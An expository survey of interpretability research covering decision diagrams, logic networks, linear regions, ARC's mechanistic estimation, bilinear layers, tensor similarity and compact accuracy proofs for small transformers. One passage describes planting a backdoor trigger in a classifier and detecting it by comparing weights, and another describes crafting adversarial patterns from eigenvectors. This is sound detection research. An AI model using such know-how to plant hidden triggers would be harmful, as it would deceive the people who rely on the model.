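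Shi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It was 98.74% accurate, and its diagram had 5,900 nodes. For one image of a zero, the smallest sufficient explanation was three white pixels. They filled in the other 253 pixels to make an image that looks like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero. The explanation is faithful, and it shows that the network had learned a few pixels that separate the training images rather than the shape of a digit.

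The diagram also showed which pixels the network does not use. Some lay along the right and bottom edges, where no filter reached. Others formed a block near the middle that only one filter read, and the final neuron did not use that filter's output.

In another test, two networks with the same design but different random starting weights learned to tell ones from twos, with similar accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. Averaged over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, it took 11.77 pixel changes to alter the first network's answer and 3.62 to alter the second's. These averages are exact, but nearly all possible images are random speckle. On the test images, the difference was much smaller, with averages of 4.47 and 2.61.

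The method depends on coarse weights. If the weights are whole numbers, a diagram for one neuron only needs to represent the running total, so its size is at most roughly the number of inputs times the sum of the weights. Each extra digit of precision multiplies the number of possible totals by ten. For a single neuron with all 256 pixels as inputs, one-digit weights gave about 97.8% accuracy and two-digit weights gave 98.6%. With five-digit weights, all ten attempts ran out of memory.

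### Networks made of logic gates

A network can also be built from logic gates from the start. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) surveys designs in which each unit has two inputs and training adjusts a probability for each gate the unit might be, such as AND or OR. After training, the unit keeps only its most probable gate.

Li, Kratsios and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* that their version produces a valid logic circuit whatever the weights are, and that a large enough network can represent any Boolean function. The first guarantee concerns only the network's form, so it also holds for a circuit that gets every answer wrong.

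To compare their networks with ordinary ones, they call a unit Boolean if it takes at most two different values over all binary inputs. Every unit in their networks is Boolean by design. In ReLU networks trained on the same tasks, about 11% of the units in the first hidden layer were Boolean, and about 20% across all layers. The ReLU networks did slightly better on the tasks, reproducing the entire truth table in 98.7% to 99.9% of cases, depending on their size, compared with 97.1% for the gate networks. Training used the full truth table, so these figures measure how well each network could fit a table, not how well it would fill in missing rows.

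The low share of Boolean units in the ordinary networks shows that most of their units cannot each stand for a single true-or-false statement, so someone who reads them that way will misdescribe the network. Li and colleagues also take it as a reason to doubt that ordinary networks reason, which goes too far. A unit that computes x₁ + x₂ fails the test because it has three possible values, but counting is a valid step in a logical calculation.

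Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, reverse the usual order and find the explanation before the network. Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. It picks the few inputs that seem to matter most, judging by how often flipping one changes the correct answer between two training examples.
2. It finds the majority answer for each combination of those inputs, and a standard logic minimiser called Espresso turns the resulting table into a short formula.
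3. It looks at which examples the formula gets wrong and repeats the process on those errors, so that each new formula says when to flip the previous answer.

A second program then builds a ReLU network from the finished circuit, gate by gate. If s is the sum of two binary inputs, then max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1) computes OR, and max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) computes XOR ("exactly one of the two"). For s = 0, 1 and 2, the first expression gives 0, 1 and 1, and the second gives 0, 1 and 0.

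The network therefore matches the circuit on every binary input. Ghoukasian and Kratsios claim nothing about inputs between 0 and 1, and they warn that further training may destroy the match. That risk makes the network less useful, because the circuit can already make the predictions, and the main reason to have a network version is to train it further, either alone or as part of a larger model.

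The compiled network's accuracy depends on whether its rounds use the right inputs. In one test, the answer depended on 8 of 15 inputs, each round could use 8, and there were 1,000 training examples. The compiled network was 99.3% accurate, compared with 72.7% for an ordinary ReLU network of matching size. In another test, with 20 inputs and the complete truth table as training data, each round could use only 6 of the 8 relevant inputs. The compiled network was 91.8% accurate, compared with 100% for the ordinary network.

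### Continuous inputs and linear regions

Continuous inputs can't be listed in a finite table, but a ReLU network still divides them into finitely many linear regions. A linear region is the set of inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off ReLUs. Within a region, every layer is linear, so the whole network is too. In principle, a list of the regions with the linear formula for each would describe the network completely.

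The length of the list depends heavily on the number of inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer of n ReLUs, each ReLU switches on or off at a straight line, and n lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces. For 100 ReLUs, that is 5,051 pieces. With three inputs the maximum is 166,751, which a computer can still list easily, but with ten inputs it is about 19 trillion.

Depth can multiply the regions even with only one input. The function 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½) uses two ReLUs. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding its output into a copy of itself gives two peaks, and each further copy doubles the number of straight pieces. Ten copies use 20 ReLUs and produce 1,024 pieces.

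A trained network with n ReLUs usually has far fewer regions than the maximum of 2ⁿ patterns. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, still consider a full listing generally infeasible, even for small networks. Their method starts from one input and explores only the regions needed. It is meant for controllers, such as the software that steers an autonomous vessel, and answers two kinds of question.

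Suppose a vehicle's controller reads its speed v and the gap d to an obstacle, in suitable units. The controller has one ReLU, h = max(0, v − d). The score for "brake" is h, the score for "continue" is always 1, and the higher score wins. At v = 3 and d = 1, h is 2, so the vehicle brakes. To explain this decision, the method lists the conditions for being in the current region (v − d > 0) and for braking to win there (v − d > 1). It then uses a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, to remove any condition that follows from the others. This leaves v − d > 1, and the vehicle brakes for every input that satisfies it.

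At v = 1 and d = 3, the ReLU is off and the vehicle continues. To answer "why not brake?", the method first checks whether braking could win anywhere in the current region. It can't, because the score for braking is 0 throughout. The method then flips one ReLU, then two if necessary, until it reaches a region where braking can win. Here one flip is enough, and the explanation is the condition that separates the two regions, v ≤ d. This explanation is true but easy to misread, because the vehicle doesn't brake as soon as v exceeds d. It brakes only when v − d is more than 1.

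A "why" explanation takes little computation, roughly one linear program per neuron. A "why not" explanation may in the worst case require searching all 2ⁿ patterns, although Woods and colleagues expect the search to stop early in practice. They are more concerned that people may be unable to read the explanations, because every condition may involve every input and the number of conditions grows with the number of neurons. Describing a region by its corners is easier to follow, but a region in D dimensions can have about 2ᴰ corners, so this is practical only for very few inputs. The method covers only fully connected layers, and they have not yet tested it with users. They suggest training networks with sparse weights so that each condition involves fewer inputs.

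### Explaining accuracy with ten parameters

An explanation can also account for a network's accuracy over a whole distribution of inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, treats such an explanation as a mechanistic estimate, in which accuracy is deduced from the weights rather than measured by running the network on examples. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters for testing the limits of this approach.

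The networks that ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest. The smallest has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. It keeps two hidden values, which start at 0. A version that ARC built by hand shows how this can work:

- After the first number, x₀, the hidden values are max(0, x₀) and max(0, −x₀). The first minus the second is always x₀, so the pair stores the number whatever its sign.
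- After the second number, x₁, they are max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁).
- The score for the first position is the first hidden value minus the second, which is x₁ − x₀. The score for the second position is the opposite, x₀ − x₁.

In the hand-built network, the first position scores higher exactly when x₀ is smaller, so the network is always right. The trained network's weights have the same signs but slightly different proportions. Its two scores differ by a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six linear regions the input is in. In four of the regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to prove that every answer is right. The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two, so the network is always right there only if a₀ and a₁ are exactly equal. Training made them equal to within about 1 part in 2,048.

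This discrepancy tilts the network's decision boundary slightly away from the line x₀ = x₁, leaving two thin wedges in which the answer is wrong. Together the wedges span about 1/2,048 of a radian, out of 2π for the full circle. The test inputs are normally distributed, so every direction is equally likely. The error rate is therefore about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured. Estimating such a rare error by running the network would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

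### When is an explanation complete?

ARC uses two standards to judge a mechanistic estimate. The first is whether the estimate gets closer to the true accuracy than random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The second, surprise accounting, measures how much luck the explanation leaves unexplained. A check that had a 1 in 2 chance of coming out as it did adds one bit of surprise, and a check that had a 1 in 2,048 chance adds eleven.

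For the 10-parameter network, checking the signs of all the weights and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits. Comparing a₀ with a₁ in four regions takes 4 more, and finding them nearly equal in the other two takes 22, for a total of 40. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is no more than the bits of optimisation that went into choosing its weights (picking the best of 1,024 candidates, for example, takes 10 bits). Nobody has measured the amount of optimisation exactly, but ARC thinks 40 bits is plausible, since making a₀ and a₁ so nearly equal probably took optimisation during training.

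The same region-by-region approach would fail this standard in a much deeper network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and checking each one adds to the total, so the total would soon exceed the number of bits needed to write down the weights. An explanation longer than the network may be correct, but it doesn't show a pattern that makes the network simpler to describe.

The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. It has too many regions for ARC to accept a case-by-case explanation. The researchers found that parts of the network were approximately symmetrical, so one calculation could cover several cases. Their estimate was about as efficient as sampling, and they think they "more-or-less" understand the network fully, though they are less sure than for the smaller one. They also used what they learned to build by hand a version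 that is 99.99% accurate.

### The network with 432 parameters

The third network reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and is 95.3% accurate. ARC has put substantial effort into it without fully explaining it, but some parts are clear. The values of neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far (or 0, if every number so far is negative). At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of the two neurons' old values, and neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or 0 if it doesn't. For the sequence 3, 1, 5, the pair's values are (0, 3), (3, 0) and (3, 2), which sum to 3, 3 and 5.

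Neurons 1 and 6 use this pair to approximate the maximum with one recent number left out. This helps find the second-largest number, because the maximum drops to the second-largest if the omitted number was the largest, and otherwise stays the same. ARC built a network by hand that does this for all ten positions with 22 hidden neurons and 99% accuracy.

The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't be doing exactly this. ARC has described five of them, and most of the other eleven are densely connected to the rest. The five descriptions are also approximate, and their errors grow as the neurons get more complex. Without a way to track these errors, ARC can't combine the descriptions into an estimate of the network's accuracy.

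One reader of ARC's post found that four of the neurons closely follow a linear function of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. Another, Keane, found that the network makes no mistakes if every number except the top two is replaced by 0, and that it works differently depending on which of the two comes first. Once the order and spacing of the top two are known, the pattern of active ReLUs is largely predictable, and ordinary linear algebra can describe the whole calculation. Keane was unsure whether this met ARC's requirements. An explanation that relies on patterns observed while the network runs would not, because the patterns have to follow from the weights.

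ARC has set an open challenge to find a method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. To rule out lucky guesses, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights many times and averaging the method's error over the resulting networks. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough, although any large language model could easily do the network's task.

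### Competing with random sampling

Sampling is hard to beat because it works on any network. Averaging a network's outputs on N random inputs gives an estimate of the mean output whose expected squared error is the output's variance divided by N, however complicated the network is. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that every network has an explanation about as long as its list of weights, and that a general program can use this explanation to match the accuracy of N samples in roughly the time it takes to run the network N times.

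The principle as stated so far has a loophole because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore requires the program to answer randomly chosen questions about the network using the same explanation. ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so it relies on its researchers to judge which methods count.

The possible gain is greatest for rare events. Suppose a failure occurs only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The failure then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so we would need about 10¹⁸ random runs to see it once. If we know the conditions are independent, we can estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

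ARC intends these explanations to be used by a program rather than read by people, and expects that they may be as large and as hard to read as the network itself. So far, the estimates come with an expected error but no proven bound that holds for every network. Proofs of accuracy for small transformers do provide such a bound.

The principle has had one clear success, on untrained networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates a network's average output without running it. The method approximates the distribution of values in each layer as a normal distribution with small corrections, and calculates how each layer changes that distribution. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling random inputs with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate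 some probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with an error below 30%.

The method relies on the weights being random. Training can make large, specific departures from a normal distribution important, and the method doesn't track them. ARC hopes to give the method hints about which departures matter, updating the hints at each training step, but expects this to be much harder than the random case.

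## Bilinear layers: reading a network's function from its weights

A ReLU network with continuous inputs is hard to describe in full because its formula changes from one linear region to the next. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input and has no other nonlinearity, so one quadratic formula holds for every input. Anyone can work out that formula from the weights, without using data or running the network.

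### From a gated layer to a symmetric matrix

Many language models contain gated layers. A gated layer computes two linear functions of its input x, passes one of them through an activation σ, and multiplies the results entry by entry (written ⊙):

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx).

Another matrix then mixes the entries of g(x) into the layer's outputs. SwiGLU, the most common version in competitive models, uses a smooth activation called Swish for σ. Removing σ leaves a bilinear layer, g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

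Each entry of g(x) is now a product of two weighted sums. Multiplying it out gives a coefficient for every pair of inputs, and mixing the entries only adds such coefficients together. One can therefore write the coefficients for any output as a square matrix. Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same number, only the total of their two coefficients matters, and splitting it equally between the two positions gives a symmetric matrix Q. The output is then

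xᵀQx = the sum of Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all i and j.

Two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when these symmetric matrices are equal, even if the layers have different weights W and V. We can therefore check a claim that two layers are equivalent on all inputs just by comparing their matrices.

A symmetric matrix also has a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … of length 1, its eigenvectors, each with a number λᵢ, its eigenvalue. They turn the formula into a sum of squares:

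xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

For example, suppose a layer computes y = x₁x₂. Its matrix has 0.5 in the two off-diagonal positions and 0 on the diagonal. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, and the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Putting them into the formula gives

0.5·((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − 0.5·((x₁ − x₂)/√2)² = x₁x₂.

The two eigenvector terms add up to the function's exact value for every input. For example, at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the terms are 6.25 and −0.25, which sum to 6.

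The same formula bounds the error from leaving terms out. If no omitted eigenvalue exceeds 0.01 in absolute value, the output changes by at most 0.01 times the squared length of x. This proves a maximum error over the declared domain of all inputs up to a given length.

Finding a smallest sufficient explanation can still be as hard for a bilinear layer as for other models with pairwise interactions, because the layer is an additive model with a term for every pair of features. A layer without biases also can't distinguish x from −x, because the two minus signs cancel in every product. Appending a constant 1 to the input solves this by adding linear and constant terms to the formula.

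### Eigenvectors of image classifiers

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers with one bilinear layer between two linear ones. Each class then has its own symmetric matrix, whose eigenvectors can be drawn as images. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke at slightly different heights, and the next two respond to the bottom curve. Negative eigenvectors count against a 5, for instance by responding to an upward curve where the top stroke should be. For clothing, the eigenvectors look like edge detectors, such as one for the gap between trouser legs.

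Few of the eigenvectors matter much. In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and Rigg kept ten eigenvectors per digit in a 300-dimensional model and lost less than 1% of its accuracy. The most important eigenvectors were similar across models trained from different random weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means identical directions, 0 means perpendicular ones).

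Pearce and colleagues tested their method on a public challenge with a known answer, in which researchers had to work out how a network labelled digits. The hidden rule was to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. The team trained a bilinear network on this task and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed the required resemblance. Unlike earlier solvers, they didn't need the training data or a hint, but they did have to change the architecture, because their method doesn't work on the challenge's original network.

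If the eigenvectors describe what a classifier computes, they should also show how to fool it. To test this, Pearce and colleagues took the ten most important positive eigenvectors and calculated, for each, a pattern that activates it but not the other nine. Adding the patterns for the digit 3 to test images lowered accuracy significantly more than adding scrambled versions of them, and made the network answer "3" more often. The researchers constructed these patterns without any further training or running the network. In another network, trained without added noise, the eigenvectors had large values at the image's edges, where pixels are almost always blank. A pattern confined to pixels that fewer than 1% of images use was enough to cause errors.

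These attacks are evidence that the eigenvectors affect the output, which the algebra already guarantees, but not that an eigenvector means what its picture suggests. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, for example, the three images that most activate the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 are all 4s. The classifier presumably still classifies these 4s correctly because a negative eigenvector, which responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, cancels the effect. Squaring also lets an image activate an eigenvector by matching either its positive or its negative parts, so one eigenvector can represent 1s that slant in two different ways.

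The sum of squares is also not unique. The product x₁x₂ also equals ¼(2x₁ + ½x₂)² − ¼(2x₁ − ½x₂)², and there are infinitely many other versions. Eigenvectors give the version whose directions are perpendicular, but meaningful patterns need not be perpendicular. Pearce and colleagues expect this to limit how readable the eigenvectors are when many of them matter. Readability also depends on training. Adding noise to the inputs during training gave much cleaner pictures, although the guarantee is the same for clean and messy pictures.

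*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this division. In its framework, an explanation is faithful if someone can use it to reconstruct what each component computes, up to a chosen error, and this can be measured. The explanation's simplicity depends on the reader's goals and abilities. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, a more compressed decomposition allows shorter explanations, but measuring compression doesn't test whether a particular label is right.

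### A circuit for "not good"

An image classifier has an output for each class, so it is clear which matrices to look at. The layers inside a language model have no labelled outputs, so Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to find directions to study. A sparse autoencoder is a type of replacement network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features. The language model they studied has 33 million parameters and writes simple children's stories.

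They then chose an output feature that is active on words such as "not" and "never" and affects whether the next word is likely to be positive or negative. Its matrix has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, which is close to the pattern for x₁x₂. The feature roughly multiplies a measure of negation by a measure of sentiment, so it becomes active only when both are present. The sum of the terms for these two eigenvalues had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activity, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active.

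The weights determine the interactions between features exactly, but they don't determine what the features should be called. The paper describes the same group of input features as boosting negative words in one paragraph and as positive sentiment in another. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit. For broader evidence, they examined features in three models of up to 335 million parameters. Two eigenvectors were usually enough for a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active.

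This result depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. Training an autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but hardly changed the reconstruction error. A low correlation may therefore mean only that the autoencoder needs more training. Autoencoders also learn from data, so the choice of what to explain still depends on a dataset, even though the explanation comes from the weights.

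### Stacking layers and replacing attention

Stacking two bilinear layers gives a polynomial of degree up to 4, and stacking L layers gives one of degree up to 2ᴸ. One can decompose such a network by treating each eigenvector of the last layer as an output of the layer before it and repeating this step back to the input, but the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth.

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) avoid this growth by keeping only the most important directions at each layer, judged by their effect on the whole network. In a three-layer classifier for photographs of house numbers, they removed about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. They prove a bound on how much such a cut can change the network's coefficients as a whole, but not on how much accuracy it can lose, so the 70% figure comes from testing.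 The first two layers were almost linear, so the last layer's eigenvectors were easy to trace back to the pixels, where they looked like digits.

The bilinear networks were slightly less accurate than ordinary networks, although the paper's abstract describes their accuracy as equal. With one to four layers, they scored 83.8% to 86.5%, while ReLU networks of the same depth scored 85.7% to 88.0%.

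Language models are usually transformers, which alternate layers like these with attention. Attention lets each position in a text collect information from other positions. The model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every position. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the model uses these weights to average the values. Softmax contains exponentials, so attention's output isn't a polynomial.

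Bilinear attention removes softmax. It computes two scores for each pair of positions, from two separate sets of queries and keys, and multiplies them to get the attention weight. Two queries, two keys and a value each contribute one factor, so the output is a polynomial of degree 5. A transformer built only from such parts is multilinear, meaning that a single table of coefficients, or tensor, describes the whole network. The table is far too large to write out, but the layers' weights store it in a compact form.

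### Comparing two networks without data

Equal coefficients prove that two networks are the same, but researchers often want to know how far apart two networks are, for example before and after further training. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a measure called tensor similarity. For networks A and B with one multilinear layer, it is

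sim(A, B) = E[A(x)·B(x)] / √(E[|A(x)|²] · E[|B(x)|²]),

where E is the average over inputs whose entries are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. For polynomials, an exact formula gives these averages from the coefficients, so no one has to sample any inputs.

The score lies between −1 and 1. It equals 1 exactly when one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's on every input. The proportionality holds even on unusual inputs because two polynomials that agree almost everywhere agree everywhere.

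Suppose A computes x₁x₂ and B computes x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Their similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If x₃ is 0 throughout the available data, no test on that data can tell the two networks apart. But a score just below 1 proves much less than a score of exactly 1. If the extra term is 0.1x₃x₄, the similarity is 0.995, but the outputs differ by 10 when x₃ and x₄ are both 10.

For deep networks, the algorithm works through the layers in order without writing out the full tensor. To keep the computation feasible, it ignores the order of factors only within each layer. A score of 1 still proves that two networks compute the same function up to scale, but a low score no longer proves that they differ. For example, one two-layer network can square x₁ and x₂ and multiply the results, while another multiplies x₁ by x₂ and squares the product. Both compute x₁²x₂², but the published algorithm gives them a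 similarity of 0.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues gave a network a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes its behaviour when a trigger appears. They trained a one-layer classifier on images of house numbers, then continued training with 10% of the images marked with a small black diamond and labelled "9". The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. They then compared versions of the network saved before and after they added the backdoor. The table shows the average similarity within each of these two groups minus the average similarity between them, so a larger number means a clearer separation.

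| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity detected the change without using the trigger, and examining individual outputs pointed to the affected class. But the method needs an earlier, clean version of the network for comparison. It shows only that the function has changed, and harmless training can also change it. It doesn't reveal the trigger.

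In a second experiment, a classifier learned the digits 0 to 8, then also learned 9, then forgot it after further training without 9s. Tensor similarity for the output "9" grouped the network that had forgotten the digit with those that had never learned it. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also compared 101 saved versions of a language model with two bilinear attention layers and no other layers. Tensor similarity showed several distinct phases of training, while other measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest. The researchers did not establish what the model learned in each phase.

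Any tensor similarity score below 1 depends on the assumption that inputs are independent and normally distributed, which real inputs rarely are. One experiment tested how much this matters by training small networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions. For eight of the distributions, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with similarity measured on the actual inputs. The correlation was 0.61 for the ninth, where the fourth number was fixed at −10, which left many of the weights with no effect on the answer. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the networks had no biases and their accuracy was only about 50% or less on six of the nine distributions.

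### What it costs, and whether deployed models are close enough

Replacing only the gated layers slightly reduces performance. The table combines tests by Pearce and colleagues on six-layer language models with tests from *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025). Loss measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Test | Bilinear | ReLU gate | SwiGLU |
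|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer language model, same data (loss) | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Six-layer language model, same training time (loss) | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |
| Four-layer language model (loss) | 1.907 | 1.902 | 1.904 |
| Clothing images (accuracy) | 84.6% | 84.2% | 86.8% |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data, but each step took longer, so the advantage disappeared when training time was equal. Abohwo and Mosen propose a new activation that nearly closes the gap on clothing images, with 86.2% accuracy. The layer's eigenvectors resemble those of bilinear layers, with a similarity of at least 0.95 for the most important ones. But the layer is no longer quadratic, so the eigenvectors don't reproduce its function exactly.

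Replacing attention reduces performance more. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained language models of about 500 million parameters and found that the version with both replacements needed about 4% more batches of data to reach the same loss. Nearly all of the extra data was needed because of the change to attention. Bilinear attention also added 10% more parameters, and smaller models did much worse with it, perhaps because the training settings had been tuned for softmax at that size. Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. The models also rescaled their queries and keys in a way that isn't polynomial, so the 4% figure doesn't come from a fully multilinear network.

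Most deployed models have both Swish gates and softmax, and the exact decomposition applies to neither. Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, a trained model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually making its Swish gates linear during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for equally long without the change. So a similar model can do without Swish, but the eigenvectors describe the converted model, which may not compute its answers the way the original does. The converted model's attention also still used softmax.

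Other researchers apply the same algebra to ordinary models. *TensorLens* (2026) writes an entire transformer as a linear operation, but the tensor depends on the input, so each tensor describes the transformer on a single input. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) trains a bilinear replacement network on a language model's activity. One can read the replacement's quadratic features exactly from its weights, but this doesn't prove the original model uses them.

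Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their method excludes most leading models, but argue that multilinear networks would still be useful for testing ideas about interpretability. Riggs sees a use for them in small, specialised systems that need to be highly reliable, but doubts that anyone would build a frontier model this way if the penalty at scale were as high as 50%. Both uses depend on people being able to understand the networks, and an exact formula may be too long to read. In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to explain ordinary networks by splitting them into polynomial terms, but found that there were exponentially many terms. Riggs expects the same approach to fail on multilinear transformers for the same reason, and is looking for smaller circuits within them instead.

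## Proofs of accuracy that use the known form of attention

The algebra of bilinear layers does not work with softmax, but a small transformer with ordinary attention still has a simple exact form. Researchers have used that form to write compact proofs, which establish a lower bound on a model's accuracy and are shorter than a proof that runs the model on every input.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using a task small enough to check by brute force. They trained 151 transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible sequences.

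### Three paths through one layer

Each model has a single attention layer, with one set of queries, keys and values, and nothing else between its input and output. It gives its answer at the last position. Three parts determine the score of each possible answer:

- The QK circuit decides where to look. It gives each number in the sequence an attention score, which depends on that number and on the last one, and softmax turns the four scores into attention weights.
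- The OV circuit decides what to copy. It determines how much each number would add to the score of each possible answer if it received all the attention.
- The direct path carries the last number straight to the output, bypassing attention.

Leaving position aside, the score of answer c for the sequence t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄ is

w₁V(t₁, c) + w₂V(t₂, c) + w₃V(t₃, c) + w₄V(t₄, c) + D(t₄, c),

where the w's are the attention weights, V is the OV circuit's table and D is the direct path's. Both tables have 64 rows and 64 columns, as does the table of attention scores, and anyone can compute all three by multiplying the model's weight matrices. Two smaller tables add the effects of position. This decomposition is exact for any weights, and the only nonlinear step in it is a softmax over four numbers.

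The architecture doesn't determine what the tables contain, so Gross and colleagues examined those of one trained model and then confirmed the pattern in all 151. The attention score hardly depends on the last number, but it rises steadily with the number receiving attention, and each increase of 1 in that number multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The OV table mostly copies, raising a number's own score about 22 above the average of the others. The direct path and the position tables have little effect.

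In the sequence 10, 20, 12, 19, for example, about 77% of the attention goes to 20, 23% to 19 and almost none to the other two. If full attention to a number adds 22 points to its score, 20 gets about 17 points and 19 gets about 5, so the model outputs 20.

### What the architecture proves by itself

Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that, for every model with this architecture, a certain computation on the weights never returns more than the model's true accuracy. The second is a record of running that computation on a particular model. The theorem is short, so the number of operations in the computation is a good measure of the proof's length.

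An interpretation of the model guides the choice of computation, but the theorem holds whether or not the interpretation is right. If it is wrong, the bound is low but still valid, so a reader doesn't have to trust whoever proposed the interpretation. Like many verifiers, the theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues left bounding the rounding error to later work.

The proofs handle unexplained parts of the model with something like ablation. Ordinary ablation replaces a component's activity with zero or an average, while the proofs replace it with the most harmful value it could have. If the model's answer is still right with that value, it is also right with the real one.

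The simplest computation runs the model on every sequence, which takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and returns the exact accuracy. A much shorter one relies on the form of attention. Take one sequence and one wrong answer. The right answer's lead over the wrong one is

D + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄,

where D now stands for the direct path's contribution to the lead and dᵢ is the contribution from copying the number at position i. Each weight wᵢ is exp(sᵢ) divided by the same positive total, where sᵢ is the attention score. Multiplying the lead by that total doesn't change its sign. Because the weights add up to 1, the result is the sum of exp(sᵢ)(D + dᵢ) over the four positions. Once we fix the largest and last numbers, every other number contributes its own separate term, as features do in an additive model.

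In the sequence 10, 20, 12, 19, replacing both 10 and 12 with whichever of the two has the lower term can only reduce the sum. So if the model answers 20 for both 10, 20, 10, 19 and 12, 20, 12, 19, it must also answer 20 for the original sequence. The computation therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values, which is 64 here. The proof allows for position by assuming the worst possible order of the numbers.

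The cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. Almost all of the proof follows from the architecture. The only fact it uses about the learned weights is that position hardly matters, so assuming the worst order lowers the guaranteed accuracy only slightly.

The saving is larger for longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is far beyond any computer. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average.

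### What an interpretation adds

A proof with fewer cases has to use what the models learned. Gross and colleagues wrote 100 sub-cubic strategies, for a total of 102 with brute force and the cubic proof. The sub-cubic proofs group all numbers that are below the largest by at least some gap, and assume that copying any of them does as much harm as copying the worst one in the group.

This works because numbers much smaller than the largest get little attention. Copying the largest number typically gives the right answer a lead of at least 7, while copying a smaller one could favour a wrong answer by about 43. A number 1 below the largest gets about a third as much attention, which reduces 43 to about 13, still more than the lead. A number 3 below gets so much less attention that 43 falls to 1.1, which is less than the lead.

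The computation counts a sequence as wrong if it contains a number too close to the largest. So with a gap of 4, the proof can cover at most (61/64)⁴, or 83%, of all sequences, even if the model gets every one right.

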